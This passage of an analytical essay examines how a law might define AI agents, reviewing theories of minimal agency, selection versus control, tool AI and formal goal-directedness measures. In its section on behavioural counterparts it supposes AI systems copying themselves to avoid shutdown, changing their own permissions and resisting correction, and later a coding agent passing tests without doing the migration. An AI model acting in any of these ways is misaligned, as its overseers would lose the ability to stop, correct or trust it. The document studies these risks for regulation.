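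Their four levels of agency may be more useful to a regulator than the mathematics. The levels are pursuing a goal, switching between goals, generating goals, and determining one's own acts. A thermostat reaches the lowest level, while the scheduled assistant switches between goals and perhaps generates some.

### Why harm does not require genuine agency

Taken strictly, the 2009 definition excludes all six cases because none of them produces or sustains itself. The excluded cases include the three most dangerous: the coding agent, the scheduled assistant and the transfer agent.

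Unless the assistant adjusts its behaviour in order to stay in service, it resembles the kitten, whose needs are met by others. Its survival does depend on how it behaves, because customers cancel their subscriptions to a bad assistant, but the company does the work of maintaining it.

The three conditions exclude the dangerous cases because they concern where a system's boundary, activity and norms come from. The damage a system can do depends instead on what its outputs change, what it has permission to reach, and whether anyone can step in. Suppose two transfer agents have the same access to the same bank account, and one somehow has norms of its own. If both send the money to a fraudster, the customer loses the same amount. Genuine agency is therefore neither necessary for harm, as the tornado also shows, nor sufficient for it, since many bacteria are harmless.

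Barandiaran and Almendros would accept much of this. They criticise writers who dismiss language models as mere statistical machines and infer that the main danger is people taking them too seriously. Those writers overlook what the systems can do. Their example of compounding errors is an automated cook that is 98% accurate but still puts a mixture of eggshells, salt and flour in the fridge. If a company proved to a regulator that its product is not a true agent, that would not be evidence that the product is safe.

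Van Lier and Muñoz-Gil go further and treat the lack of agency as a reason for caution. They argue that people can trust agents like themselves with responsibility, but that systems with only some agent-like qualities still need fail-safes and checks on their output. This contrast overstates how far people trust human agents, since banks also require a second signature from their employees. Barandiaran and Almendros expect genuine artificial agents to be the most dangerous assistants, because a system that can create its own norms can also revolt. On either view, the finding that today's systems are not agents is no reason to exempt them from control.

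An enactivist can reply that the theory is meant to explain what agency is, not to classify hazards. Barandiaran and colleagues call their subject "minimal agency" because they do not expect the definition to fit every legitimate use of the word, and they intended it to guide experiments and models. The reply succeeds, although they also remark in passing that the three conditions seem to fit most uses of "agency", including legal ones. Laws about AI agents are an exception, because their drafters want to cover software that meets none of the conditions in full.

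### Behaviour that resembles the conditions

The theory may still help a regulator who sets aside the question of origins and looks for behaviour with similar effects. Each condition has a rough counterpart that an inspector could check without deciding whether the system is truly an agent.

| Condition | Counterpart in behaviour | Related harm |
|---|---|---|
| Individuality | Acts to keep itself running, for instance by copying itself to another machine | People cannot shut it down |
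| Interactional asymmetry | Changes its own permissions, schedule or connections | It reaches things its owner never approved |
| Normativity | Keeps to a goal after correction, or adopts new goals | It works against its owner's wishes |

Self-maintenance is the most important of these for safety, and it does not require a will to live. Suppose the coding agent's goal is to finish moving to the new database. It cannot finish if someone stops it, so a system that plans well enough could find that avoiding interruption helps complete the task. Because the engineer supplied the goal, the norm is not the agent's own by the enactivist standard, but an administrator trying to shut the agent down would face the same problem as if it were. Experiments are needed to establish how often models behave like this.

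The counterpart needs careful wording, because harmless software also keeps itself running. Many servers restart themselves after a crash, as their administrators intend, so a rule that covered every self-restarting program would be far too broad. A narrower rule would cover a system that continues, or arranges to continue, after someone with the authority to stop it has tried to do so. It would include a program that had copied itself elsewhere before the attempt, but not a server that shuts down on command.

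Changes to permissions and connections are easier to check, since ordinary security logs can record them. Defining asymmetry by these changes also works better than defining it by the equations, because the regulator can specify in advance which conditions count. For example, a rule might count any new credential but ignore temporary files. The coding agent would often pass such a test, but the payroll program would pass only if someone had given it the power to change its own access.

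The counterpart to normativity overlaps with goal maintenance, one of the four criteria under examination, and it has to distinguish persistence from disobedience. A coding agent that tries another method after an error is persisting, as it should, but one that carries on after the engineer has told it to stop is disobeying. A thermostat holds its target through changes in the weather but switches to a new one when its owner turns the dial.

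None of the three counterparts applies to the transfer agent, because in its ten seconds it does nothing to stay in operation, gains no new access and doesn't resist correction. It can do the damage with just the permission it starts with.

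## Searching for an answer and steering events

Theorists of minimal agency look at where a system's goals come from, while researchers in AI alignment, who study how to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend, have focused more on how a system reaches a goal. This brings them closer to the difference between an agent and a long computation. They start from optimisation, which here means reaching an outcome that would be unlikely by chance. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the dangers of advanced AI, proposed measuring it by how small a target a process hits in a space of possibilities. Demski (2019), in *Selection vs Control*, replied that this notion combines two different things.

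### Selection and control

Demski's example of selection is simulated annealing, a standard algorithm for problems with too many possible answers to check one by one. Suppose a delivery firm wants a short route through 50 towns. The program starts with any route, swaps two towns and measures the result. It keeps the new route if it is shorter. If it is longer by a distance d, the program still keeps it with probability e^(−d/T), where T is a "temperature" that falls during the run. Accepting some longer routes early helps the program avoid getting stuck on a route that no single swap can shorten, even though shorter routes exist. After perhaps a million trials, it prints one route. No van moves during the search, so trying a terrible route uses only electricity.

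A heat-seeking missile is an example of control. It has sensors and steering, and it flies once. If it turns too far left in the third second, it has to correct from its new position, and it may already have lost the target. Its sensors help it steer during the flight, but the full result comes too late to affect the steering.

| | Selection process | Control process |
|---|---|---|
| Retrying | Can try any option, including one it rejected earlier | Follows a single path |
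| Early choices | Leave later options as good as they were | Can spoil or remove later options |
| What counts | The final output | Every step |
| Feedback | A score for each candidate | The full outcome, too late to use |
| Mode of work | Offline: bad intermediate results do no harm | Online: results must be acceptable throughout |

Demski doubts that any one of these differences could serve as the definition. The quality of feedback does not separate search from control, because many search algorithms get only rough scores, and a thermostat with a perfect thermometer would still be a controller. Whether early choices affect later options does not separate them either. A gambler who faces several slot machines with fixed odds (a multi-armed bandit) has the same options at every turn, but Demski counts this as control because each pull wins or loses real money.

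The contrast between offline and online works best, although natural selection is hard to classify. Demski considers it an obvious selection process, but it operates online, on living populations. A commenter on the post doubted that it is a good example of selection, because earlier results of evolution make up much of the environment in which later organisms must survive.

The slot machines are probably the most useful of these examples for a lawmaker, because they show that a process can repeat the same trial indefinitely and still do damage if the trials have consequences.

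Selection is also easier to measure than control. An observer can list the options, see their scores and compare the chosen option with a random one. A controller takes only one path, so any measure of its power depends on assumptions about what else could have happened and which goal to attribute to it. Causal and compression-based measures of agency are attempts to make these assumptions precise.

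### Internal search as a criterion

Demski was responding to *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019), which defines an optimiser more narrowly. The paper is about mesa-optimisation. Training searches through possible neural networks, and mesa-optimisation occurs when the network it finds also runs a search, possibly for something other than what the training rewarded. Under the paper's definition, a system is an optimiser only if it searches internally through outputs, plans or strategies for those that score well on an objective it explicitly represents. A bottle cap keeps water in a bottle, but it is not an optimiser because the search for a working design was done by its designer and not by the cap.

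Demski accepts the verdict on bottle caps but thinks the definition also leaves out much more powerful things, and sets out a ladder:

- *Bottle cap*: it has no meaningful sensors or means of acting, and does one job very predictably.
- *Thermostat*: it corrects deviations through a feedback loop. Real thermostats store a target temperature, but a more complex device of this kind might not represent its target in any one place.
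- *Plant*: it works like a very complex thermostat and achieves complicated results with no apparent stored target.
- *Guided missile*: it may have a simple model of where its target is, but it probably steers by formula and compares no alternative plans. Demski is unsure how real missiles work.
- *Chess program*: every move counts towards winning the game, so it is a controller, but it chooses each move by searching through many possible ones.

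Only the chess program clearly meets Hubinger and colleagues' definition. Demski thinks that things become agent-like somewhere lower down, without fixing the point.

Internal search would work badly as a legal test in the six cases. The proof search passes easily, although it is the least dangerous of them. Whether the coding agent passes depends on what happens inside its language model, and researchers disagree about that. *Gradient descent doesn’t select for inner search* (2022) argues that the usual method of training neural networks does not particularly favour search. Programmers like search because it keeps programs short, but a neural network has a fixed amount of computation, and any it uses to compare options is unavailable for a better rule of thumb.

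Participants in the discussion below the post contrast two DeepMind game-playing systems. AlphaZero considers tens of thousands of positions before a move, while AlphaStar plays the strategy game StarCraft at a very high level, probably without weighing many options. They could not agree on what counts as search. Human problem solvers may evaluate only a few dozen possibilities directly. The post's author considers this hardly search at all, while a commenter considers it an advanced kind of search.

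A company could exploit this uncertainty. A coding agent that runs the first plausible command can delete the same files as one that writes out three plans and chooses between them.

Hubinger and colleagues concede in a footnote that search may be neither necessary nor sufficient for optimisation towards a coherent but unsafe objective, which is their main concern. Commenting on Demski's post, one of them defended the focus on search with low confidence, arguing that a system that searches should keep finding outputs that suit its objective even in an unfamiliar situation, whereas a controller seems more likely to stop working. The commenter agreed that behaviour is what causes the harm, but said they had found no workable distinction based on behaviour alone. If the argument is right, internal search is a reason to expect a system to keep pursuing its goal, so it is more useful as a warning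 sign for inspectors than as a dividing line in a statute.

Alex Flint's *The ground of optimization* offers a test based on behaviour. Flint defines an optimising system as one that tends to move from a wide range of starting configurations to a small set of target ones, even if something disturbs it on the way. A program that finds the square root of two by repeatedly adjusting a guess x to reduce (x² − 2)² qualifies, because it still arrives at 1.414 if someone overwrites the guess with 3 halfway through. So does a building crew, which replaces walls that someone removes overnight. A capped bottle fails, since water that gets out does not return. Flint also considers how many kinds of disturbance a system withstands, whether its optimising part is separable from what it optimises, and whether a tiny change could redirect it to another target. A tree withstands many kinds of disturbance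 but has no separable optimising part, while altering a few memory cells can redirect a robot. Because trees and square-root programs both qualify, the class is too wide to exclude long computations. But it matters which disturbances a system corrects. The proof search can recover from changes to its own working memory, whereas the coding agent may also undo a change that a colleague has made to a server.

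### Where the distinction blurs

Selection and control often occur inside each other. The chess program searches through positions that exist only in its model of the game, then makes a move it cannot take back. The search succeeds if it finds moves that score well in the model, but the program succeeds only if it wins. Demski compares this difference to the one between a map and the territory. A coding agent also combines selection and control when it drafts several migration plans and then carries one out.

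Control can also occur inside a search. Each trial uses computing time that the program cannot get back, so choosing the next trial well is a small control problem. Some algorithms model where good answers are likely to be. Conversely, engineers often produce controllers by selection, for example by training a robot's software on thousands of simulated attempts.

These cases led Demski to suggest that selection and control may be two kinds of analysis rather than two kinds of object. If so, a statute that left the choice of analysis open would have a serious problem, because a company could describe its product in whichever way suited it. As with the feedback test, the remedy is to count only effects outside the machine. The classification then depends on whether the system has any such effects before it delivers its result.

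For example, while the proof search runs on a closed machine, a rejected step wastes only computing time. Suppose the operators let the search rent cloud computers. If it rents a hundred machines on Monday, it has less money to spend on Thursday, and abandoning the proof will not recover the money. Suppose they also let it write intermediate results to a library that other researchers use. A faulty entry can spoil their work while the search is still running, and their corrections change what the search reads next.

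The statement to be proved and the search algorithm are the same as before. New permissions have turned a selection process into a control process, and an auditor can look up when someone granted them.

The transfer agent is harder to classify because it takes only one consequential step, so "only the final output counts" and "every step counts" mean the same thing. The classification depends on whether the software sends the payment or only shows it to the user.

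### Tool AI

Holden Karnofsky, then co-executive director of the charity evaluator GiveWell, drew that distinction in 2012. In *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*, he argued that the institute, which wanted to ensure that any superhuman AI had goals compatible with human ones, had overlooked a safer option, an AI that works as a tool. His example was Google Maps, which scores many possible routes and displays the best one, leaving the driver free to ignore it.

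In Karnofsky's account, tools and agents both start by calculating which action A would maximise a quantity P, given the data D. A tool then displays A along with its likely effects and the alternatives, while an agent carries out A. Programmers can usually write either version, so he thought people should picture advanced AI as a tool by default.

Karnofsky also answered some objections. If the tool needs more data, it can recommend collecting them and leave the decision to people. If it helps improve its own design, the process can stop after a set number of rounds and produce another tool. People might still build agents to get ahead of their rivals, but he thought this called for security measures against reckless builders.

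In *Reply to Holden on 'Tool AI'*, Yudkowsky preferred to call such systems "non-self-modifying planning Oracles". Planning raises a difficulty, because a plan can itself call for an agent. *Tools want to become agents* points out that the AI is one of the most effective resources its user has, so the best plan the AI can find may be to put the AI in charge.

The essayist Gwern makes two broader arguments in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, one of them economic. If human review takes up half the time of each decision, even an infinitely fast program can only double the speed of the process. The faster the software gets, the more a company gains by removing the reviewer. Reviewers may also stop improving the decisions. Gwern reports that in chess tournaments for teams of humans and computers, humans at first chose most of the moves, but from around 2007 human mistakes, some as trivial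 as a misclick, increasingly decided games.

Gwern also argues that agents make better tools. Suppose a program must find the point on a scale where a material fails, to within a thousandth of the scale's length. If it tests random points, it needs on the order of a thousand tests. If it can choose each test based on the previous result, it can halve the remaining range every time and finish in about ten. An agent can also refrain from acting when acting would not help, so in principle it need never do worse than a tool.

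The economic argument has held up well, since many companies now sell agents. *Aren't AIs just tools?*, a web page accompanying the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, adds that developers make their systems more agentic because users want it.

The argument from performance proves less than it seems to, because Gwern counts as "actions" many choices that have no effect outside the machine, such as which part of an image to examine more closely. AlphaGo, a program that learned the board game Go from human games, became superhuman by playing against itself, and those games had no effect on the outside world. A system can gain a good deal from choosing its own trials without permission to act on the outside world. The pressure towards real agency is strongest where useful information comes only from real experiments.

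### Scientist AI

*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) presents the most detailed recent proposal for keeping a powerful AI from being an agent. They argue that dangerous agency requires intelligence, affordances (the range of actions available) and goal-directedness (preferring some outcomes to others). Their proposed "Scientist AI" would keep the intelligence, greatly reduce the affordances and have no goals. One component would generate theories that explain the available data. The other would take a question and a possible answer, and return the probability that the answer is true. It would keep no memory between questions. Besides helping scientists, the system could act as a guardrail by estimating the chance that an agent's proposed action will cause harm and blocking the action if that chance is too high.

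*AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025) describes the proposal as an architectural bet that people have less reason to fear deception and power-seeking if growing capability goes into explanation and prediction. The bet depends on whether training can produce a predictor with no hidden goals.

Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, set out how it might. The training data would record most text as something a person said, so that the system learns to explain human aims instead of copying them. The training would also never reward a prediction for its effects on the world. They prove a bound of the form:

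- P(dangerous predictor) ≤ C × R

R is the largest share of dangerous predictors at any level of training error, and C is the most that training could multiply that share. For illustration, if one predictor in a billion were dangerous and training could raise this a thousandfold, the chance of getting a dangerous one would be at most one in a million. The paper argues that R and C are small because serious harm would take many coordinated errors, which nothing in training encourages, but it does not measure either. Most of the safety case therefore rests on assumptions that still need testing.

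Predictions can also change what they predict. For example, a forecast of a bank run may cause one. The 2026 paper proposes that the predictor estimate what would follow if its forecast were released. Sometimes several different forecasts would each come true if published, and the surrounding software would then choose between them by explicit, audited rules. This arrangement is sensible, but it means that part of the system chooses which outcome occurs.

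That surrounding software is the main obstacle to exempting such a system from rules on agents, because a coding agent is still an agent even if the predictor inside it has no preferences about outcomes. The 2025 paper acknowledges that a user could repeatedly ask a Scientist AI what an agent would do to achieve some goal, carry out the answers and feed back the results. This is a tool loop. The 2026 paper's guarantees do not cover deliberate misuse or agents that people build this way. *AI Safety* (2026) gives the example of a scaffold that proposes deploying a software patch, and argues that the whole system still needs independent checks.

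### Harm from answers alone

A system that only answers questions can still do harm through the people who act on its answers. The 2025 Scientist AI paper mentions malicious users who might ask for help with biological weapons or tailored propaganda, and proposes that the system withhold answers that carry too high a risk. Answers may also do harm later. *llms as a planning overhang* raises the possibility that plans written by today's models will be available to future agents, which would weaken a policy of restricting agents and promoting everything else.

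Correct answers can cause harm even when every user means well. Gwern points out that drivers who all follow their navigation apps can make traffic worse, an effect related to Braess's paradox. Suppose 4,000 drivers cross a city by two routes. Each route has a wide road that always takes 45 minutes and a narrow one that takes one minute for every hundred cars on it. With the drivers evenly split, the trip takes 20 + 45 = 65 minutes. An app that has no goal and controls no cars then shows drivers a very quick side street linking the two narrow roads. Using both narrow roads is now the fastest choice for each driver, whatever the others do, so everyone does it and the trip takes 40 + 40 = 80 minutes.

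A pause before action still helps, but how much depends on whether the person can check the answer in the time available. A proof checker can verify a formal proof without trusting the program that found it. A user who sees a proposed payment can compare the account number with last month's, but may stop checking after fifty correct payments. Gwern expects people to check a tool less as they come to trust it more.

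The pause disappears if the recipient is another program. A developer could split the transfer agent into two programs, one that only calculates the payment and one that sends whatever the first returns. Taken separately, the first is a tool and the second is as simple as a payroll program, so a definition applied to each one alone would not cover the agent they form together.

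## Formal tests for agents

Several groups of computer scientists have proposed formal tests for whether a system is pursuing a goal, and most of these tests build on the work of the philosopher Daniel Dennett. Dennett distinguished two ways of predicting what something will do. A person can take the physical stance, using the laws of physics and knowledge of how the thing is built, or the intentional stance, treating it as a rational agent and working out what it would do given its beliefs and desires. On this view, a system is an agent if the intentional stance is the more useful way to predict it. The resulting tests do not require a theory of life or consciousness, but they can give different results for the same system.

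### Agents and devices

Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, compare two descriptions of the same behaviour. A *device* is a mapping from inputs to outputs, such as "if the room is too cold, start heating". An *agent* is a system that more or less maximises some function, such as closeness to the target temperature. The observer calculates how probable the behaviour would be under each description and applies Bayes' rule:

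- P(agent | behaviour) = M_agent / (M_agent + M_device)

M_agent is the probability of the behaviour averaged over all the agents the observer considers, and M_device is the same average over devices. The formula assumes that an agent and a device are equally likely before the behaviour is observed.

Three of Dennett's examples show how the comparison works. Newton's laws predict the path of a falling stone, whereas saying "it wants to reach the ground" doesn't explain the path's shape. A thermostat is a borderline case because both descriptions are about equally simple. A mechanical description of the network that proposes moves in AlphaGo would be an enormous list of numbers, but "it wants to win at Go" is short. The network only reacts to the current board position, so a purely reactive system can count as an agent.

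Orseau and colleagues tested the method by steering a triangle around a small grid with walls and four coloured balloons. The device descriptions assumed that the triangle reacted only to the cell in front of it and its own last move, which still allows more than 10^14 different rule tables. The agent descriptions assumed that it had one of the balloons as a goal and some rate of error. The table shows the negative logarithm of each probability, so a lower number means a better explanation.

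| Path | Device | Agent | Better description |
|---|---|---|---|
| Circles for 25 steps | 18.01 | 37.48 | Device |
| Turns whenever it meets a wall | 20.09 | 45.55 | Device |
| Goes straight to the magenta balloon | 18.16 | 11.31 | Agent |
| Reaches the blue balloon in 66 steps instead of 36 | 83.53 | 72.04 | Agent |
| Heads for one balloon, then for another | 64.49 | 30.30 | Agent |
| Moves at random for 100 steps | 141.64 | 144.11 | Device |

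For the magenta balloon, the difference of 6.85 gives odds of e^6.85, or about 940 to 1, in favour of an agent.

The path that changes balloons is classified as an agent's only because Orseau and colleagues included agents that can switch goals. With fixed goals, the agent description scores 92.14, worse than the device description's 64.49. The result therefore depends on which kinds of agent the observer thought to include. Another weakness is that the formula has only two possible answers. It gives the random path a 92% probability of coming from a device, although neither description explains that path well.

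The observer still influences the result when the test includes every possible program. A device program can contain an interpreter that runs agents, so any agent can also be described as a device with a limited amount of extra code. Penalising slow programs weakens this effect but can make everything look like an agent, because the penalty does not count the computation that the agent description uses for planning. Orseau and colleagues suggest handicapping agent descriptions to compensate. A company and a regulator could choose different handicaps, each with reasonable arguments, and reach different verdicts. Biehl and Virgo (2022), in *Interpreting systems as solving POMDPs*, avoid comparing descriptions by checking whether a system's internal dynamics are consistent with holding beliefs and acting optimally on them. That check requires a model of the system's internal states, which is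 hard to obtain for a large language model.

The comparison also does little to separate agents from long computations. If a language model guides the proof search, "it is trying to prove this statement" probably predicts the search's steps better than any short table of rules. The formula does not measure whether those steps change anything outside the machine.

### Adapting to changed effects

*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) defines an agent as a system that would adapt its policy, meaning its rule for choosing actions, if its actions influenced the world differently. A company that sets a price to maximise profit fits this definition because it would change the price if it learned that customers had become more sensitive to it. A rock that happens to fit a pipe perfectly is very good at blocking water, but it is not an agent because it would stay the same size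 if the pipe were wider. The paper uses the rock to criticise the agents-and-devices test, which considers only what a system actually does, so using it may lead to mistaking a lucky fit for a purpose.

Their main example is a mouse in the middle of three squares. It chooses left or right, but there is ice on the floor. With probability p = 0.75 it ends up on the side it chose, and otherwise it slips to the other side. The cheese is on the right with probability q = 0.9. The chances of getting the cheese are:

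- Going right: 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.70
- Going left: 0.25 × 0.9 + 0.75 × 0.1 = 0.30

The mouse should go right. If the experimenter changes q to 0.1, the two probabilities swap, and a mouse that wants cheese starts going left once it learns this over repeated trials. Changing the ice has the same effect. With p = 0.25 and the cheese mostly on the right, an informed mouse chooses left in order to slip right.

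Two further experiments separate the mouse's goal from its means. If the mouse's position no longer affects whether it gets cheese, the mouse stops adjusting to the ice, so position mattered only as a way of getting cheese. If its choice no longer affects its position, it stops adjusting to where the cheese is, which confirms that it had been adjusting because of what its choice would bring about.

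Kenton and colleagues turn these experiments into an algorithm. It varies one factor at a time while holding the others fixed, records what responds, and labels some variables as decisions and others as goals. They prove that it identifies the decisions and goals correctly under certain assumptions. The strongest of these assumptions are that every agent responds optimally to every change and that the experimenter can alter any relationship in the system.

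The algorithm can go wrong when several agents interact. If a person and a robot assistant share a goal, it merges them into one agent. It would also merge an engineer and a coding agent that share the goal of completing a migration, so it would not help a court divide responsibility between the engineer and the software's developer. The algorithm can also miss an agent that achieves its goal only by influencing another agent's choices.

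The method is more helpful with a product made of several programs. Many learning systems have an "actor", which picks actions, and a "critic", which predicts the reward each action will bring. An analyst who treats only the critic as an agent could conclude that the system is not trying to influence the world, since the critic aims only to predict accurately. In the experiments, the actor and critic were two agents with different goals, and the pair analysed as a single system had an incentive to influence the world. This is a reason to test a transfer agent as a whole even if its developer has split it into two programs.

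### Systems that have stopped learning

The causal definition has the awkward consequence that a finished product may not count as an agent on its own. Suppose somebody rewires a heater so that it cools the room. The thermostat still switches it on whenever the room gets cold, which makes the room colder. Because the thermostat does not adapt, it is not an agent. But if its designers had known about the change, they would have built a different thermostat. Kenton and colleagues therefore conclude that the thermostat together with the process that created it is an agent.

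They reach the same verdict on most systems trained by reinforcement learning, in which a program learns from rewards. The training process is an agent because it would produce a different policy in a different environment, but the trained policy generally is not, because it stays the same when the effects of its actions change. Kenton and colleagues consider this an insight, since simple agents get much of their goal-directedness from whatever made them.

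Neither choice is attractive for a legislature. If the creation process counts, the payroll program is an agent, because its programmers would have written it differently if the bank had handled payments another way. Nearly all useful software would qualify for the same reason. If the creation process does not count, a frozen policy that flies a drone is not an agent, however much damage it can do.

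Language models complicate the matter further because their weights, the numbers fixed in training, normally stay the same during use, while their behaviour can change a great deal within a run. Suppose a tester alters the coding agent's machine so that the command for copying a file also deletes the original. The agent copies one file, sees from the next file listing that the original is missing, and looks for another method. The agent's policy has changed if "policy" means its way of copying files, but not if it means the complete rule that turns a prompt into an output, because that rule has only received a new input.

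The second reading fits the mouse example better. If we described the mouse's brain as a fixed rule that turns its whole history into its next move, the mouse would not be an agent either. Kenton and colleagues avoid this result by separating the trials in which the mouse learns from the one in which they measure it. A tester can do the same with the coding agent by treating the early part of a run as the learning trials. The scheduled assistant can learn from one waking to the next through its notes.

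With a language model, the tester can also describe the change in the prompt, much as one would tell a person. *The Reasons that Agents Act* (Ward, MacDermott and colleagues, 2024) defines intention in a way that suits such tests. Roughly, an agent intended to cause an outcome if another action would have been just as good for it, provided that action was guaranteed to produce the same outcome. In the paper's example, Bob burns down his garage for the insurance money and also destroys Alice's car. He intended to collect the money, because he would not have lit the fire if the money were coming anyway. Destroying the car was a side effect, because he would still have lit the fire if the car were going to be destroyed anyway.

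*Evaluating Language Model Character Traits* (2024) applies the idea to a hypothetical conversation in which a user reports a heart attack and the model advises calling an ambulance. If the model changes its advice when told that an ambulance is already on its way, it intended the user to make the call.

A tester could similarly tell the transfer agent that somebody has already paid the invoice. But a payroll program coded to skip anyone already paid would pass an equivalent test, so passing once proves little. A better test would use many changes that the designers did not foresee and count how many the system handles. The thermostat, for example, copes with an open door but fails as soon as the heater starts cooling. The result would be a score, consistent with *agency from a causal perspective*, which treats an agent's freedom to choose and its influence as matters of degree.

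Such a test could add the condition that the 1990s feedback criterion still needs. A payroll program that resends rejected payments responds only in ways its programmers wrote down, whereas the coding agent can respond to an effect nobody predicted.

### Better than chance

MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, define a numerical score, maximum entropy goal-directedness (MEG). It measures how much better than chance a model of a goal-seeker predicts a system's behaviour. For one decision with n options:

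- MEG = the maximum over β of the average of [ln P_β(action) − ln(1/n)]

P_β(action) is the probability the model assigned to the action the system took. The number β sets how reliably the model's choices serve the goal. At zero the choices are random, and as β grows the model almost always selects the best option. "Maximum entropy" means the model is otherwise as random as possible, so its only assumptions about the system are the goal and the level of success. For a series of decisions, the terms for each decision are added together.

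A mouse can see whether the cheese is to its left or right and moves towards it 80% of the time. There is no ice. Getting the cheese is worth +1 and missing it is worth −1, so the model's probability of moving towards the cheese is e^β / (e^β + e^(−β)). The best fit is β = ln 2, which makes this probability 0.8.

- Goal-seeking model: 0.8 × ln 0.8 + 0.2 × ln 0.2 = −0.50
- Chance: ln 0.5 = −0.69
- MEG: −0.50 − (−0.69) = 0.19

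A mouse that always goes to the cheese scores 0.69, the maximum for a choice between two options, and one that moves at random scores zero. A mouse that always runs away from the cheese also scores 0.69, because its behavior isn't random either. MacDermott and colleagues mention that such scores could be made negative.

The MEG score has an advantage over the causal definition, which requires the analyst to mark some variables as "mechanisms", such as the rule that determines where the cheese is. MacDermott and colleagues show that, depending on this marking, the causal definition can classify the mouse as an agent under one description but not under a nearly identical one, whereas the MEG score stays the same. The score is also zero for anything the system cannot affect.

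One test of whether a system is aiming for a goal was tried in a simulated grid of 4 by 10 squares, with a cliff along one edge and gusts of wind. The score fell towards zero as the system's moves became more random. It also fell when the task was made easier, because success at an easy task is weak evidence that a system was aiming for it. The best possible policy scored 37.8 for its assigned goal when there was a single goal square, and 16.8 when there were three.

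This is sensible as a measure of evidence but risky as a legal threshold, since an easy task such as paying an invoice can still be dangerous. A threshold on the total score would also partly measure how long the system runs, because a run with 1,000 two-way choices can score up to 693, compared with 0.69 for a single choice. Dividing by the number of choices helps, but then the result depends on how one describes a choice. The transfer agent's maximum is 0.69 if the choice is whether to pay, but ln 1,000,000, or 13.8, if the choice is which of a million account numbers to pay.

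A more basic problem with MEG is that it gives the payroll program the highest possible score. The program always pays exactly what is due, so a model with the goal of paying correct wages predicts it perfectly. MEG compares the goal-seeking model with chance, whereas the agents-and-devices test compares it with simple rules, which are a better standard for excluding ordinary software.

In *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems*, Xu and Rivera (2024) look for a measure that takes less computation. They generated 10,000 small decision problems, solved half of them for a reward and assigned random policies to the rest, then trained a classifier to tell the two kinds of policy apart. The most useful feature was whether a policy tended to stay where it was, followed by how many other states it could reach. They also report early results on a language model. Such a classifier is quick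 to run, but it learns whatever distinguishes the examples the researchers chose, which may not be the pursuit of goals.

### Results for the six cases

The verdicts in this table follow from the definitions, not from experiments. The causal column leaves out the creation process, and the last two columns count only effects outside the machine.

| Case | Agents and devices | Causal definition | MEG |
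|---|---|---|---|
| Payroll program | Device | Not an agent | Maximum |
| Thermostat | Borderline | Not an agent | High |
| Proof search | Probably an agent if a language model guides it | Not an agent | Zero until it returns its answer |
| Coding agent | Agent | Agent | High |
| Scheduled assistant | Agent, if the observer allows for changing goals | Agent, through its notes | High, if the observer guesses its goals |
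| Transfer agent | Too few choices in one run to tell | Agent if it adapts to a warning before it pays | Depends on how one counts its options |

The causal definition sorts the cases best. It excludes the proof search and the payroll program but includes the two systems that work unattended with broad access. It can also include the transfer agent if the tester describes the change in the prompt, because the agent has no time to discover it. These results depend on ignoring the creation process and counting only outside effects, two choices the definition leaves open.

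### Frames of reference

Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025) argue in *Agency Is Frame-Dependent* that every test requires such decisions. They take the three conditions of Barandiaran and colleagues, list adaptivity as a separate fourth, and claim that each depends on a frame of reference. A frame is a set of commitments about what counts as the system, a cause, a goal and a change in behaviour, and they consider the choice of frame arbitrary. Their argument is philosophical, and they acknowledge that they have no formal proof.

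A property can depend on a reference frame and still be useful in law. A parked car moves at about 30 kilometres per second relative to the sun, but speed limits work because everybody measures speed against the road. To use the four properties in the same way, a statute would need to specify an equally clear reference frame for each.

**Individuality.** Abel and colleagues cite the physicist Niels Bohr's example of a person holding a stick, which can count as part of the person or part of the surroundings depending on what the person is doing. In a learning system, the boundary could enclose the whole neural network and its random number generator, or only the last few layers, and the agent's best policy can depend on which boundary is chosen. A statute could settle the boundary by defining the system as the model, its scaffolding and its credentials, plus any other program that acts on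 its output without human review. Including those other programs would keep a transfer agent inside the boundary even if it were split in two, although enforcement would be harder if different companies ran the two halves.

**Source of action.** When a wrecking ball knocks over a wall, the wall moves, but the ball and its operator are the source of the movement. For less obvious cases, Abel and colleagues rely on a point that Kenton and colleagues concede, which is that the causal test's results depend on the variables in the analyst's model. If the analyst omits a decision, the algorithm labels the effects of that decision as decisions instead. Similarly, the scheduled assistant seems to start itself only if the model leaves out the timer. A law could provide that neither the timer nor the person who set it months ago is the source of what the assistant chooses to do after it starts. That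 would be a decision about responsibility, which is a legislature's job.

A fixed policy gives different outputs in different situations, so it is adaptive if any change in output counts, but not if the underlying rule has to change. The same disagreement arises over language models with fixed weights. A statute could count changes in behaviour within a run, whether or not the weights change, and let the regulator specify the test conditions. The regulator would have to keep some of those conditions secret, because developers could otherwise add a rule for each one.

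**Normativity.** This property would be the hardest to specify in law, because every behaviour fits some goal. Abel and colleagues note that a broken thermostat stuck at 20° can be described as wanting exactly that setting, and a rock as wanting to convince everyone that it is a rock. Mathematically, a goal that values all outcomes equally is consistent with any behaviour, so behaviour alone cannot reveal a system's goal. Researchers exclude trivial goals by adding a principle, such as a preference for simple goals. A law could adopt such a principle, but it would still not decide between two sensible goals that lead to the same actions.

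Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, develop this last objection by varying the mouse example. A mouse that heads for the cheese may want that particular piece, any cheese at all, or something to eat later. Its behaviour looks the same until these goals require different actions. The same difficulty arises with the coding agent, since the goals "move the records" and "make the migration tests pass" predict the same commands until the agent finds a way to pass the tests without moving the records.

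In another variation there is no cheese, so a mouse that craves cheese behaves no differently from one that does not, and both have a MEG of zero. In a third, a black hole swallows the mouse whichever way it goes, so random and purposeful movement lead to the same result. If a second mouse competes for the cheese, each one's best move depends on the other's, and the calculation grows exponentially with the number of possible decisions. Rajcic and Søgaard conclude that a goal-directedness score describes how well a system fits a chosen model and is not an objective property of the system.

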